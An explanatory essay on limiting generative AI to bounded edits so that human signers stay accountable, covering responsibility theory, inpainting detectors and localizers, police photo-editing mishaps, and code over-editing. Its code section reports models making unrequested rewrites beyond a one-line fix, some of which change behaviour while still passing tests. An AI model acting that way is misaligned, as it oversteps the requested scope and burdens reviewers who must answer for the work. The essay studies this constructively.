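# Limiting AI to Partial Edits as a Way to Keep Humans Accountable

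## Partial and whole generation, and what holding someone responsible requires

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or program code on request, can supply a small piece of a work or all of it. Suppose a lawyer has written a twenty-page brief and asks an AI system to tighten one paragraph. She compares the new version with her own before filing the brief. A colleague describes his case to the same system, asks for a whole brief, and reads the twenty pages it produces before filing them. Both lawyers answer to the judge for what their briefs say, and courts have already sanctioned lawyers over AI errors in their filings. But the two differ in how much of the brief each could have vouched for before the AI contributed anything.

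The lawyer with the fourth paragraph used partial generation, in which AI produces a bounded part of a work and a human makes the rest. Her colleague used whole generation, in which AI produces the complete work from an instruction and a human reviews or signs it. The boundary is the region, passage or set of lines that an AI edit should stay within. The signer is the person who approves, files or publishes the work under their own name. People who favour partial generation argue that it keeps errors easier to find and responsibility easier to assign.

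### From autocomplete to end-to-end output

Most use falls somewhere between the two lawyers. The usual stopping points, from the smallest AI contribution to the largest, are these:

| Way of working | What the AI produces | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | The next few words or lines | Writes the rest, and accepts or ignores each suggestion |
| Masked image edit | New content for a marked region of a photograph | Supplies the photograph, marks the region, judges the result |
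| Targeted patch | A change to particular lines or sentences that fixes a stated problem | States the problem and reads the change |
| Full draft with human revision | A complete first version | Cuts, corrects and rewrites it |
| End-to-end output | The finished work | Gives the instruction and approves what comes back |

The range from partial to whole generation is most finely graded in software. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) sort AI coding into six levels by what the tool may do without permission and what a human still approves. At the lowest level, a programmer accepts or rejects every suggestion before it enters the file. Two levels up, the tool proposes edits across many files and the programmer approves each set of changes. Two levels above that, the tool plans, writes, tests and submits its work unattended,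 and the human sees only the finished outcome. At the top level, the human approves only the policies that govern the tool and any exceptions to them.

Jha and colleagues' levels describe how a tool is used, so the same product can be in the middle of the scale for one task and near the top for the next. The size of an edit therefore doesn't determine how autonomously the system worked. A system that works overnight and submits a one-line fix to a program that people wrote has done partial generation, although nobody watched it work.

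With text, the kind of change matters as well as its length. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), written for academic publishers, separates improving the clarity of language from drafting content, and counts significant rewriting as drafting. If a lawyer asks for a tighter paragraph and gets a new argument, the AI has drafted content, even if the change is only a few sentences long. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) draws a line at the content plan, the choice of what the piece will say. Its heavy-rewriting prompt lets a model merge, split and restructure the sentences of a news article as long as it keeps every fact. Its full-generation prompt gives the model a brief introduction and leaves it to select, organise and add the content. Neither definition fits the heavily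 rewritten article well, because it keeps all of the reporter's facts but may keep hardly any of the reporter's sentences.

Bounded edits also add up. If a programmer accepts two hundred completions in a week, each one is partial generation, but by the end of the week the model may have written most of the file. The definition requires that a human made the rest, and the human's part can shrink to almost nothing without anyone deciding that it should.

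### How the tools work

Many image generators are diffusion models. Engineers build them by adding random noise to a very large number of pictures and training a neural network to estimate that noise. Subtracting the estimate leaves a cleaner picture. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, with a text prompt guiding each step. In inpainting, the user marks a region of an existing image (the mask), and the software fills it with generated content that fits the surroundings. One common method restores the original picture outside the mask after every step. Whether the rest of the photograph stays unchanged depends on the method.

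A code-completion tool runs on a large language model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text it receives. The editor sends the model some of the code around the cursor and displays the predicted continuation. The programmer accepts it with a keystroke or types over it.

A coding agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. The developer states a goal in plain language, and the host program loads relevant files into the context window, the block of text the model reads at one time. The model then issues tool calls, such as a request to run a command or install a package, and the host program carries them out. Error messages and failed tests go back into the context window, and the model tries again. An agent can search the code and open files itself, whereas completion tools work from context the editor chose beforehand. *Promises, Perils, and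 (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) treats this difference as central. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes the change in the developer's role as "from driver to reviewer".

Code reviewers rely on two conventions that predate AI tools. A diff shows what changed between two versions of a file, marking removed and added lines differently. A pull request is a set of code changes that a contributor submits for review before they are added to a project. Neither by itself shows whether a person or a model made a change.

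### Four senses of accountability

People use the word "accountability" for at least four things, and a work can have some of them without the others.

One requirement for holding someone responsible is being able to trace who did what, which takes a record. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, grades such records from none, through informal notes and saved prompts, up to a history that an outsider can verify. He puts human review on a separate scale, because a fully logged text can still contain factual errors and a fully reviewed one may have no logs. He labels his own article as AI-generated through iterative conversation, fully reviewed by a human, and only partly traceable.

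The second sense is being able to check a work, which means that somebody with the time and skill can find its errors. Such people may be scarce. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, describes a paradox in which organisations adopt AI to relieve their most skilled staff and then need those same skills to validate its output. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, participants used AI for quick first drafts and then did "release work", the study's term for making a draft safe to send to a client. They counted the time as saved only if the release work succeeded.

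Understanding a work requires more than checking it. A careful assistant can verify every citation in a brief without being able to explain why the argument is structured as it is. In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) treats authorship as a position from which a person gives reasons: the author can defend the work, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it.

Answering for a work means bearing the consequences if it is wrong. This is the easiest kind of responsibility for institutions to impose, because a rule can assign it to whoever signs the work. A court can make a lawyer answer for a brief that he never understood and nobody checked.

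### Three accounts of misplaced responsibility

On most accounts, whether it is fair to hold someone responsible depends on how much control they had. Matthias starts from that principle in *The responsibility gap* (2004). An operator who runs an ordinary machine as its manual describes accepts responsibility for it, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from its specification. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict its behaviour, and nobody has enough control over some of its actions to deserve blame for them.

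Matthias had in mind machines such as a self-navigating Mars vehicle and an elevator that adapts to traffic in its building. Most generative tools do not retrain themselves with each use, so his argument applies to them only in part. His point that no one can directly read the information stored in a neural network still applies. He also considered having a human expert verify each output and take responsibility for it, but rejected this remedy for a cancer-diagnosis program because its developers meant it for places without an expert. A law office already has an expert, so the open question there is whether she can verify the output.

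*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons that had wide support but no detailed theory. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires the system's behaviour to lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and knows that others may rightly hold them to account for it.

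Someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on is "in the loop" but not in control. A complete log is not enough to satisfy the tracing condition either, because it may lead to a person who understood nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also hold that designers can and should combine high autonomy with human control, so their account does not automatically favor small edits.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines cases in which people are blamed for failures they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the crew. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft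 where the job is largely to monitor automation. American news coverage nonetheless centred on the pilots' errors. Someone who has one hour to read a long AI draft before signing it is in a comparable position, because they can be blamed for its errors however little they were able to check. Cao describes a related asymmetry, in which users are blamed when AI-assisted work causes harm but have trouble claiming full credit when it succeeds.

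### The case for partial generation

The argument for partial generation is that it gives the signer enough control to make blame fair. Much of that control comes from what she already knows. The lawyer who wrote her own brief and had the AI edit only the fourth paragraph had already decided what to include. She knows what that paragraph has to establish because she wrote the paragraphs around it, and she can compare the edit with her earlier version. Her colleague, who had the AI generate his whole brief, has no earlier version. He must judge every citation in twenty pages and also notice what is missing, such as a precedent that hurts his client's case, with nothing on the page to alert him.

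Partial edits are also easier to repair. Matthias's example of a fully responsible person is the traditional programmer, who writes a program statement by statement and whose errors "can always be identified, isolated and fixed". The lawyer who reviews a small edit in a diff is in nearly the same position. If the new paragraph is wrong, she can restore the old one and leave the other pages unchanged. She chose where the AI would work and for what purpose, compared the result with her own text, and accepted it. She therefore had the knowledge and the choice between alternatives that Matthias requires of a responsible person.

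Some practitioners give the same advice for reasons of speed. In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy argued for partial autonomy in AI tools. In February of that year, he had coined "vibe coding" for accepting AI code with little inspection. *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules Again* (2025), a summary of the talk, lists the working rules: setting small and concrete tasks, keeping AI-generated changes as small as possible, and making each cycle of generation and human verification quick. Visual diffs help because a person can see a change faster than they can read a description of it.

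Public judgement also seems to depend on the amount of help. Cao cites a 2025 study by Formosa and colleagues, who found that people attribute less authorship and responsibility to a human creator as outside help increases. The decline did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a human or an AI.

Cao nevertheless denies that the amount of manual work determines authorship. Someone who enters dozens of prompts may do little more than choose among the system's outputs, while someone who delegates most of the execution may still decide the theme, the structure and the standard the work has to meet. If Cao is right, and if the point also applies to accountability, the AI's share of the work is at best a proxy for how much human judgement shaped the result.

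The case for small edits depends on five conditions, and only the one about the boundary is specific to partial generation. A whole draft can also have a record, a competent checker and a signer who understands it. The claim is therefore that bounded edits should meet those conditions more reliably than whole drafts, or with less effort.

1. The edit stays inside its boundary. If the AI also alters a date in paragraph nine, a lawyer who rereads only paragraph four will miss it.
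2. A record shows what the AI did, and it reaches the people who later need it, such as an editor or the next programmer to maintain the code.
3. A checker can find the AI's errors. A short passage takes less time to read, though an invented citation may be no easier to recognise when everything around it is sound.
4. The signer understands the result well enough to explain and defend it, including how the new part bears on the rest of the work.
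5. Someone answers for it. A particular person or organisation bears the consequences of an error, and had enough control over the work for that to be fair.

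## Masked image edits: what changes outside the mask and what detectors see

Whether an edit stays inside its boundary is easiest to define for a photograph, because a mask marks every pixel as inside or outside. But most inpainting tools work on a compressed copy of the whole picture, so the picture they return can differ from the original everywhere. The differences outside the mask are usually too faint for people to notice. Many AI-image detectors still respond to them, so whether they catch an edit depends heavily on what the software did to the area outside the mask.

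### How latent inpainting works

Stable Diffusion, FLUX and similar tools are latent diffusion models, which remove noise from a compressed version of the picture (the latent) because working on full-size pixels is slow. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) compares them with RePaint, which works directly on pixels. RePaint takes about nine minutes to fill a hole in a 256-by-256 image, while latent models take under thirty seconds for a larger image on the same hardware.

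The user supplies a photograph *x* and a mask *m*, a grid with 1 in the region to replace and 0 elsewhere. A neural network called the encoder compresses the whole photograph, including the part outside the mask. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers at each position, so a 512-by-512 colour image goes from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. The software shrinks the mask to the same width and height as the compressed image.

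Generation then runs from pure noise towards a clean latent. At each step the software combines two latents, by a rule that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Order within Chaos*, write as

$$z_{t-1} = m \odot z^{\text{gen}}_{t-1} + (1-m) \odot z^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}$$

The first term holds the network's latest estimate of the new content. The second holds the original photograph's latent, with enough noise added to match the current step. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position, so the rule keeps generated content inside the mask and the original's latent outside it. When the last noise is gone, a second network, the decoder *D*, turns the finished latent into pixels:

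$$\hat{x} = D(z_0)$$

The mask appears in the first formula but not the second. The decoder computes every pixel of the output, including those whose latent came straight from the original photograph.

The decoder cannot reproduce the pixels outside the mask exactly, because the encoder discarded some of the information it needs. Nebioglu and colleagues model a photograph as the scene plus sensor noise, the random speckle that every camera adds. The latent can hold the scene but hardly any of the speckle, which varies unpredictably from pixel to pixel. Training penalises the encoder and decoder (together, the autoencoder) for the squared difference between input and output, and the best guess for an unknown value under that penalty is its average. The speckle averages zero, so the decoder produces a smoother image than the camera recorded. The proof assumes that the latent carries almost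 no information about the noise, an assumption they support with measurements but do not present as guaranteed. They found the same pattern in the newer SDXL and FLUX.1 models, though FLUX.1 keeps sixteen numbers per position and alters the background less.

In the standard inpainted images, 43% of the total pixel change was outside the mask. Encoding and decoding a photograph without generating anything reproduced 97.3% of the background's spectral shift, which is the change in how much fine and coarse detail it contains. Running the noise-removal network added another 1.6%. The change is sometimes large enough to matter to a viewer. In portraits where the mask lay away from the face, the face scored 0.912 for similarity to the original on a face-recognition measure, where an identical face scores 1.

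One more step repairs this. The software can copy the original pixels back wherever the mask is 0:

$$x_{\text{out}} = m \odot \hat{x} + (1-m) \odot x$$

Photoshop's Generative Fill preserves the background in this way, except for a blended border around the patch. Two widely used open-source tools, Diffusers and Automatic1111, offer this as a setting. The step can leave a visible patch. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of edited photographs, omits restored versions of SDXL edits because SDXL discolours the entire image, and a discoloured patch stands out against the original background.

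### Editors that work from an instruction

Many people now edit photographs by uploading them to a chatbot and typing a request, without drawing a mask. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) reports that such interfaces often regenerate the whole image by default. The model has to infer from the wording which parts should stay the same, and it redraws those parts too. The resulting changes can be much easier to see than a loss of sensor noise.

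In June 2025, police in Westbrook, Maine, arrested six people at a house and seized drugs including methamphetamine and fentanyl. An officer asked ChatGPT to add the department's badge to a photograph of the seized items, and the department posted the result to Facebook on a Sunday evening. According to *Maine PD apologizes after posting AI-edited drug bust photos on social media* (Womack, 2025), hundreds of commenters pointed to malformed text and muddled lines. On Tuesday morning, the department posted again to deny that AI had generated the picture. It wrote that the packaging was most likely foreign and that whoever made it might have used AI to produce a knock-off label.

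A few hours later both posts were gone. The department published the unaltered photograph and explained that the app had changed the packaging while adding the badge. "None of us caught it or realized it," it wrote. The Bangor Daily News printed the two versions side by side. In the altered version, the words "Diablo" and "Suboxone" were unreadable, some packages had shrunk, and some evidence had vanished. Captain Steven Goldberg said the department would stop using AI for social media posts. Two days after the apology, the chief, Sean Lally, said it would also stop posting pictures of evidence and would update its social media policy, which was written before AI tools were in common use.

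The officer had asked for a very small edit, and the department knew who had made it, but that did not help its leaders when the complaints came in. Drug packaging often does carry gibberish, so they could plausibly attribute the gibberish in the photograph to the packaging, and they did so publicly. They found the errors only when the officer brought out the original. Goldberg said nobody in the department had known ChatGPT could change the rest of a picture. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one person who understands what the system can do, and by Goldberg's account Westbrook had none.

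Two other police forces made similar mistakes in 2026. Vancouver police used software to remove the names of accused people from a photograph of a seizure, and the published image appeared to show 50-dollar bills labelled "20" (Steacy, 2026, *Vancouver police explain ‘made with AI’ image of seized drugs, cash*). The department replaced it with a cropped version of the original photograph, since cropping hid the names just as well and could not add anything to the picture. In Auckland, a police staff member used an AI tool to try to improve a blurry photograph of a recovered bass guitar. *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (News Wire, 2026), which relays reporting by the broadcaster RNZ, says the tool put the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, on a Fender that police had valued at 4,299 dollars. The edit broke the force's own AI policy.

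Strangers caught all three errors from the lettering: garbled labels, a wrong number, and the wrong brand. They would have had much less to notice if the editor had moved a bag or changed the amount of powder in it. Nobody knows how many such pictures have gone unnoticed.

When an edit like this goes wrong, people can also disagree about who made it. In January 2024 Channel Nine, an Australian broadcaster, showed an altered photograph of the Victorian state politician Georgie Purcell, with her breasts enlarged and her dress changed to a top and skirt that bared her midriff. Nine apologised and blamed automation in Photoshop, which its staff had used to resize the picture. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, replied that such changes would have required a person's intervention and approval. Both statements could be true, since software may have drawn the midriff and a person may have accepted it.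 Nine blamed the tool rather than the people who broadcast the picture, which is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, where a human takes the blame for a machine.

### What whole-image detectors measure

Someone who suspects an image but has no original to compare it with may use a detector, a program that estimates whether AI made or altered an image. Nebioglu and colleagues designed a comparison called Inpainting Exchange to find out what these programs respond to. They assembled 30,000 matched triplets from four photo collections covering faces, street scenes, indoor scenes and general subjects. Each triplet contains a real photograph, a standard inpainted version straight from the decoder, and a restored version with the original pixels copied back outside the mask. Both edited versions contain the same generated patch, so a detector that recognises generated content should do equally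 well on both.

Most of the masks were small. The median mask covered about 4% of the image, and 76% covered a fifth or less. All three versions went through the same JPEG compression, so differences in file format could not distinguish them.

In a test of 1,000 images per service, the commercial services Hive Moderation and Sightengine distinguished real photographs from standard edits with 91.4% and 92.6% accuracy. With restored edits, their accuracy fell to 54.8% and 55.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Almost all of the drop came from missed edits. Hive flagged 83% of the standard edits but 10% of the restored ones.

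A further test shows that Corvi2023, an academic detector, mainly detects whether a picture has passed through an autoencoder. It flagged 1% of real photographs as fake, but 91% when Nebioglu and colleagues passed real photographs through the autoencoder without generating anything. It caught 89% of standard edits. Restoring the real content inside the mask while leaving the redrawn background in place lowered that rate only to 88%, whereas keeping the generated patch and restoring the background cut it to 11%. A flag from Corvi2023 is therefore some evidence of editing but little evidence that anything in the picture is false, and it could count against a photographer whose software had changed nothing of substance.

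Corvi2023 flagged only 10% of RePaint's output, which never goes through an autoencoder and needs no pasting. This is evidence that the drop in detection for restored images is not due to their being an unfamiliar hybrid or to the seam around the patch. General damage to the image does not explain the drop either, since Hive's accuracy stayed at 88% or higher after blurring, JPEG compression or an added spot of light.

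Small patches might also be hard to detect whatever surrounds them. B-Free, the most robust detector tested, was designed with inpainting in mind. Where the mask covered less than 5% of the image, it caught 95% of standard edits but 51% of restored ones, although the patches were identical. Where the mask covered more than 40%, the figures were 100% and 99%. B-Free can evidently recognise generated content when there is a lot of it, but a small edit leaves little to detect once the original background is restored.

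Nebioglu and colleagues also ran ordinary editing tools without modifying their output:

| Tool and setting | Original pixels kept outside the mask | Corvi2023 accuracy | B-Free accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusers, default | No | 95.1% | 97.7% |
| Diffusers, cropping option | Yes | 56.7% | 81.8% |
| Automatic1111, "Only masked" | Yes | 57.2% | 82.3% |
| Photoshop Generative Fill | Yes | 58.1% | 82.9% |

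Detectors that judge a whole image therefore have less to detect when an edit stays more closely within its mask. This complicates the argument for partial generation. An editor whose tool restores the background can truthfully say that the rest of the photograph is as the camera recorded it, but an outsider's detector will probably miss the edited part.

Retraining has helped only a little so far. When Nebioglu and colleagues trained B-Free further on restored images, its accuracy on such images rose from 81.1% to 84.7%. Accuracy was still only 65% when the masks were small, and 61.2% when the edits came from an inpainting model it had not been trained on.

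People did no better than the software. In a test, 153 participants from ten countries each viewed twenty images, one at a time and with no time limit, and judged whether each was real or AI-edited. They were right about 71.6% of the real photographs, 63.8% of the standard edits and 56.2% of the restored ones. The drop between the two kinds of edit is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002) and was concentrated in pictures of faces. Among images whose mask lay away from the most eye-catching part, restoring the background lowered accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on portraits and by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points on indoor scenes. Participants seem to have noticed damage to faces that the edit was not supposed to touch. They had no originals for comparison, so the result applies to a member of the public looking at a post and much less to the person who made the edit.

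### Finding the edited region

Other forensic programs, called localizers, try to mark which pixels changed. Many of them look for a break in the picture's noise or compression traces, since a pasted patch will not match the camera's traces around it. An untouched background helps these programs, so edits that preserve the background more faithfully become easier to detect rather than harder.

Mareen and colleagues made 271,788 edited images from 3,124 photographs. Some had the original background restored, and others were fully regenerated. The team set aside about a tenth of the images to test localizers, which are programs that flag edited pixels. They scored each localizer by F1, which combines the share of flagged pixels that were edited with the share of edited pixels that were flagged, and has a maximum of 1.

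| Localizer | F1, original background kept | F1, whole image regenerated |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Five other localizers scored below 0.2 on both kinds of image. Nebioglu and colleagues tested none of the eight, so the two sets of results do not conflict. A whole-image detector that relies on the decoder's traces finds very few when they are confined to a small patch, while a localizer that relies on contrast works only if the surroundings still carry the camera's noise. In *DiffusionPrint*, Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos (2026) show that the contrast disappears in a regenerated image because decoding strips fine detail from the real regions too, which moves their spectrum towards that of generated content. They trained a network to ignore this shared effect and detect the generator's own traces. Using it in place of an earlier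 noise-based signal improved localization by up to 28%.

CAT-Net's high score calls for some caution because its F1 was only 0.23 when Doi, Itier and colleagues (2025), in *DinoLizer*, ran it on images from the first version of the same collection, also with original backgrounds. CAT-Net looks for traces of JPEG compression, so a difference in how the two teams saved or resized the files might explain the gap, though neither paper confirms this. TruFor's result held up better, with an F1 of 0.71 on original backgrounds and 0.16 on regenerated ones in Doi and colleagues' own dataset.

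Doi and colleagues built DinoLizer to handle both cases. Localizers usually learn two categories, real and inpainted. These labels conflict when the whole image has been regenerated, because the decoder leaves traces in both kinds of region. DinoLizer learns a third category for regions that the autoencoder redrew without changing their content. Its average F1 across nine test sets was 0.64, against 0.41 for TruFor, the next best. The third category accounts for a modest part of that lead, since the same network trained with two categories reached 0.60. DinoLizer works better when the original background is preserved, with an F1 of 0.72 on Doi and colleagues' dataset, against 0.53 when the background is regenerated.

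FLAME, Wang and colleagues' tool for locating edited regions, relies on generated content being smooth. For each pixel, it averages the colour differences from the eight neighbouring pixels, capping large differences so that ordinary edges in the scene do not dominate. Real regions should look noisy and generated ones unusually smooth, with a spike along the border between them. Clear skies and blank walls are smooth too, so a second network trained to outline objects refines the first estimate.

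Wang and colleagues scored FLAME by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true edited regions by the total area the two regions cover. Across five datasets absent from its training, FLAME averaged 0.358, compared with 0.247 for the best earlier method. Further training on 500 images from the recent editor Qwen-Image-Edit raised FLAME's average to 0.460, although one of the five datasets came from that editor. On edits by Nano Banana, Google's instruction-based image editor, FLAME scored 0.216 before the extra training and 0.391 after it.

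FLAME's premise, that noise distinguishes the real regions of an image from the edited ones, looks weakest for fully regenerated images. Wang and colleagues' formula has the decoder redraw the real regions too, and they describe the decoder as a filter that removes fine detail, so the real regions should lose some of that noise. Routine processing weakens the signal further. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered FLAME's score on the Qwen edits from 0.321 to 0.216, and Mareen and colleagues found that AI upscaling, a common way of enhancing a photograph, significantly weakened the traces that both localizers and whole-image detectors use. These scores are progress on a hard problem, but an outline that shares less than half its area with the true one is a poor basis for telling a police department which evidence bag its software altered.

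Someone who still has the original photograph doesn't need a detector. They can subtract one file from the other, and the difference will show only the edited patch if the software restored the original pixels outside the mask. If the decoder redrew the whole image, the difference covers the whole frame, and a meaningful edit, such as the removal of an evidence bag, has to be picked out from thousands of meaningless changes. Leaving the pixels outside the mask unchanged therefore makes an edit easy to check for the person who made it and anyone they give the original to. People who see only the published picture have to rely on a detector, or on any provenance record or watermark still attached to the file.

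## Text and code edits that go further than the request

A request to fix a bug or tighten a paragraph usually doesn't mark which parts may change, so a language model must infer this from the wording, as an image editor that works from an instruction does. Researchers call it over-editing when a model changes more than the requested edit requires. How much a model over-edits depends partly on how the user words the request and partly on whether the software has the model retype the whole text or replace only one part.

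### Why a small request can produce a full rewrite

To return a complete corrected document, a language model has to generate every sentence again, token by token, including the ones that were fine. Models are generally good at copying the original from the context window, but nothing forces an exact copy. Where the model assigns a higher probability to another phrasing, it may replace the writer's.

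Researchers in automatic grammar correction distinguish minimal edits, which correct only clear errors, from fluency edits, which also make the text read more smoothly. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) links overcorrection to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also explains why the standard tests of minimal editing penalise a wrong change more heavily than a missed error. A signer has a similar reason to prefer the missed error. It was already in her draft, where she might have found it herself, but she has no reason to look for a new mistake in a sentence she has already checked.

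Several methods can limit how much a model changes. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) has one model correct the same text several times and keeps only the individual changes that enough of the versions share. The prompt can also limit edits. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Loem and colleagues, who switched GPT between minimal and fluency edits by changing only the prompt. The 2026 paper's own prompt lists grammatical error types and tells the model to correct only those.

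### Returning a patch instead of the full text

The alternative to retyping is for the model to return only a description of the change, which ordinary software then applies. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, define an edit format as a pair of functions that satisfy

$$\text{Patch}(C, \text{Diff}(C, C')) = C'$$

Here *C* is the original code and *C′* is the revised code. Diff produces a description of the change from the two versions, and Patch rebuilds the revised version from the original and that description. A full rewrite is the special case where the description is the whole new version. When the description is a patch covering only part of the code, the model never regenerates the lines outside it, so they stay exactly as they were. Copying the original pixels back outside the mask does the same for images.

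The difficulty is that models are bad at writing some kinds of patch. Cheng and colleagues trained a small coding model to answer in each of several formats, then measured how often its first attempt succeeded, averaged over five sets of editing tasks:

| Format | What the model returns | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full code | The complete new version | 57.1% |
| Minimal numbered diff | Changed lines, located by line number | 14.1% |
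| Standard numbered diff | The same, plus three lines of context | 33.2% |
| Content-matched diff | Changed lines and the text around them, which the software searches for | 54.4% |
| Function-level diff | A new version of each function that changes | 57.3% |

Models miscount line numbers, even when the numbers appear beside the code. A patch can instead locate the edit by quoting the existing text. This avoids counting and makes failures visible, because the software rejects the patch if it finds no match for the quoted text or more than one. But the model still has to write disconnected fragments, which look little like the code it learned from. Function-level patches avoid the fragments and match the accuracy of a full rewrite. However, the model retypes the whole function, so an unrequested change can appear anywhere inside it, and only the code outside is sure to stay the same.

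*PatchWrite* (2026) describes a similar system for research papers drafted by AI. When a draft has a local defect, the system replaces a few lines instead of regenerating the section, and it keeps the change only if the document still compiles and passes a check against the evidence. Readers compared sixteen pairs of finished papers in which both versions had repaired the defect. When the facts were supposed to stay the same, they preferred the patched version all sixteen times. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the idea that regenerating a section disturbs its facts. The checks are less reliable for showing whether an edit fixed the defect. When a real model wrote the patches under the final prompt, about 85% of the accepted ones passed a strict test of whether they had fixed it.

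A patch format also lets the model determine the size of the patch. If the model writes sixty new lines to fix a one-line bug, the software will insert all of them.

### Over-editing in code

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave models a function with an off-by-one error that can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding code that checked the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. The one-line fix and the 60-line fix both passed all five of the task's tests. Zhu and colleagues ran the same input through 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the task did not require a large repair.

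To measure over-editing more widely, the researchers needed bugs whose smallest fix they already knew. They took 400 short Python problems with correct solutions, averaging about ten lines, and introduced errors in one or two places in each solution, for example by changing a "less than" to a "less than or equal to" or shifting an index by one. They kept an altered program only if it failed the original tests. The smallest fix is then to undo the alteration, which in half of the tasks means changing a single token.

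Their main measure is how much further the model's repair is from the broken program than the minimal fix is:

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

*C* is the broken ("corrupted") program, *G* the minimal fix and *M* the model's repair. The distance *d* is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Comments and formatting do not count.

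Suppose the broken function has 100 tokens and one is wrong. The minimal fix replaces that token, so its distance is 1/100, or 0.01. A model makes the same replacement but also adds a 25-token input check. Its version is 125 tokens long and differs by 26 tokens, so its distance is 26/125, or 0.208. The excess is 0.208 − 0.01 = 0.198.

That is close to what models did on average. Across 50 settings (different models, many run both with and without extended reasoning), the mean excess among repairs that passed the tests was 0.195. The request in these runs ended "Fix and complete my function", and a model could reasonably read "complete" as asking for additions. A second set of runs added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". This preservation instruction reduced the excess in all 50 settings and lowered the mean to 0.131, equivalent to adding about 15 tokens instead of 25 in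 the example above.

The share of repairs that passed the tests also rose by 2.3 percentage points, from 81.5% to 83.7%, so smaller edits did not reduce correctness in this experiment. Some of the gain may be due to the experiment's design. Every program was one or two small changes away from a correct solution, so keeping the existing code was nearly always the right decision. It might not be for a function whose whole approach is wrong.

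Models differ from one another by more than the instruction changes any of them. These are some of the results for models with reasoning:

| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess, with preservation instruction | Pass rate, plain request | Pass rate, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.060 | 0.033 | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.075 | 0.059 | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.145 | 0.077 | 85.8% | 87.7% |
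| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.265 | 0.218 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.438 | 0.228 | 71.3% | 78.5% |

Even with the instruction, GPT-5.5 changed more than twice as much as Claude Opus 4.7 did without it. Reasoning made a slight difference for most models without the instruction and had no consistent effect with it. Larger models did not always make smaller edits. In one family of open models, the 32-billion-parameter version made larger edits than the 14-billion one. A high pass rate does not guarantee small edits, so a developer who wants them has good reason to choose a model that makes them.

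A large token count could come from a legitimate alternative fix. To check, Zhu and colleagues asked three experienced developers to compare 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model had written them. The majority found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 95% of the decided cases, and more faithful to the original in 97%. In a separate audit of 100 high-excess repairs, one annotator judged 79 to contain unnecessary edits, 17 to be valid alternatives and 4 to be unclear. The three developers were acquaintances of the researchers and the audit relied on one person's judgement, but agreement this close would be hard to get from a poor measure.

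The extra code often looks harmless. Among 530 of the most heavily over-edited repairs, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task afresh instead of patching it. This mostly takes up reviewers' time, because they have more lines to read. But about 35% of these repairs also changed what the function returned or what else it did. In one of them, GPT-5.5 was supposed to fix a program that records processor usage as one entry per line, but its version saved all the entries together at the end as a single list. The tests passed, but any other program that read the file line by line would probably have failed. GPT-5.5 itself assigned these labels, and when five models independently labelled a sample, they agreed least about changed behaviour, so the 35% is approximate.

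A user has to remember to add a preservation instruction, so Zhu and colleagues also tried to train the preference into a model. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with several methods and tested it on types of bug that were not in the training data. When trained to imitate minimal fixes, the model learned to reverse the kinds of damage it had seen, and it passed only 46% of tasks with new kinds. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many repairs and training favours those that score well, worked much better. A failed repair scored −0.2, and a passing one scored 0.1 minus its excess distance, so a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failure. The resulting model passed 78% of the tasks with a mean excess of 0.050, compared with 0.189 when the reward was based only on correctness.

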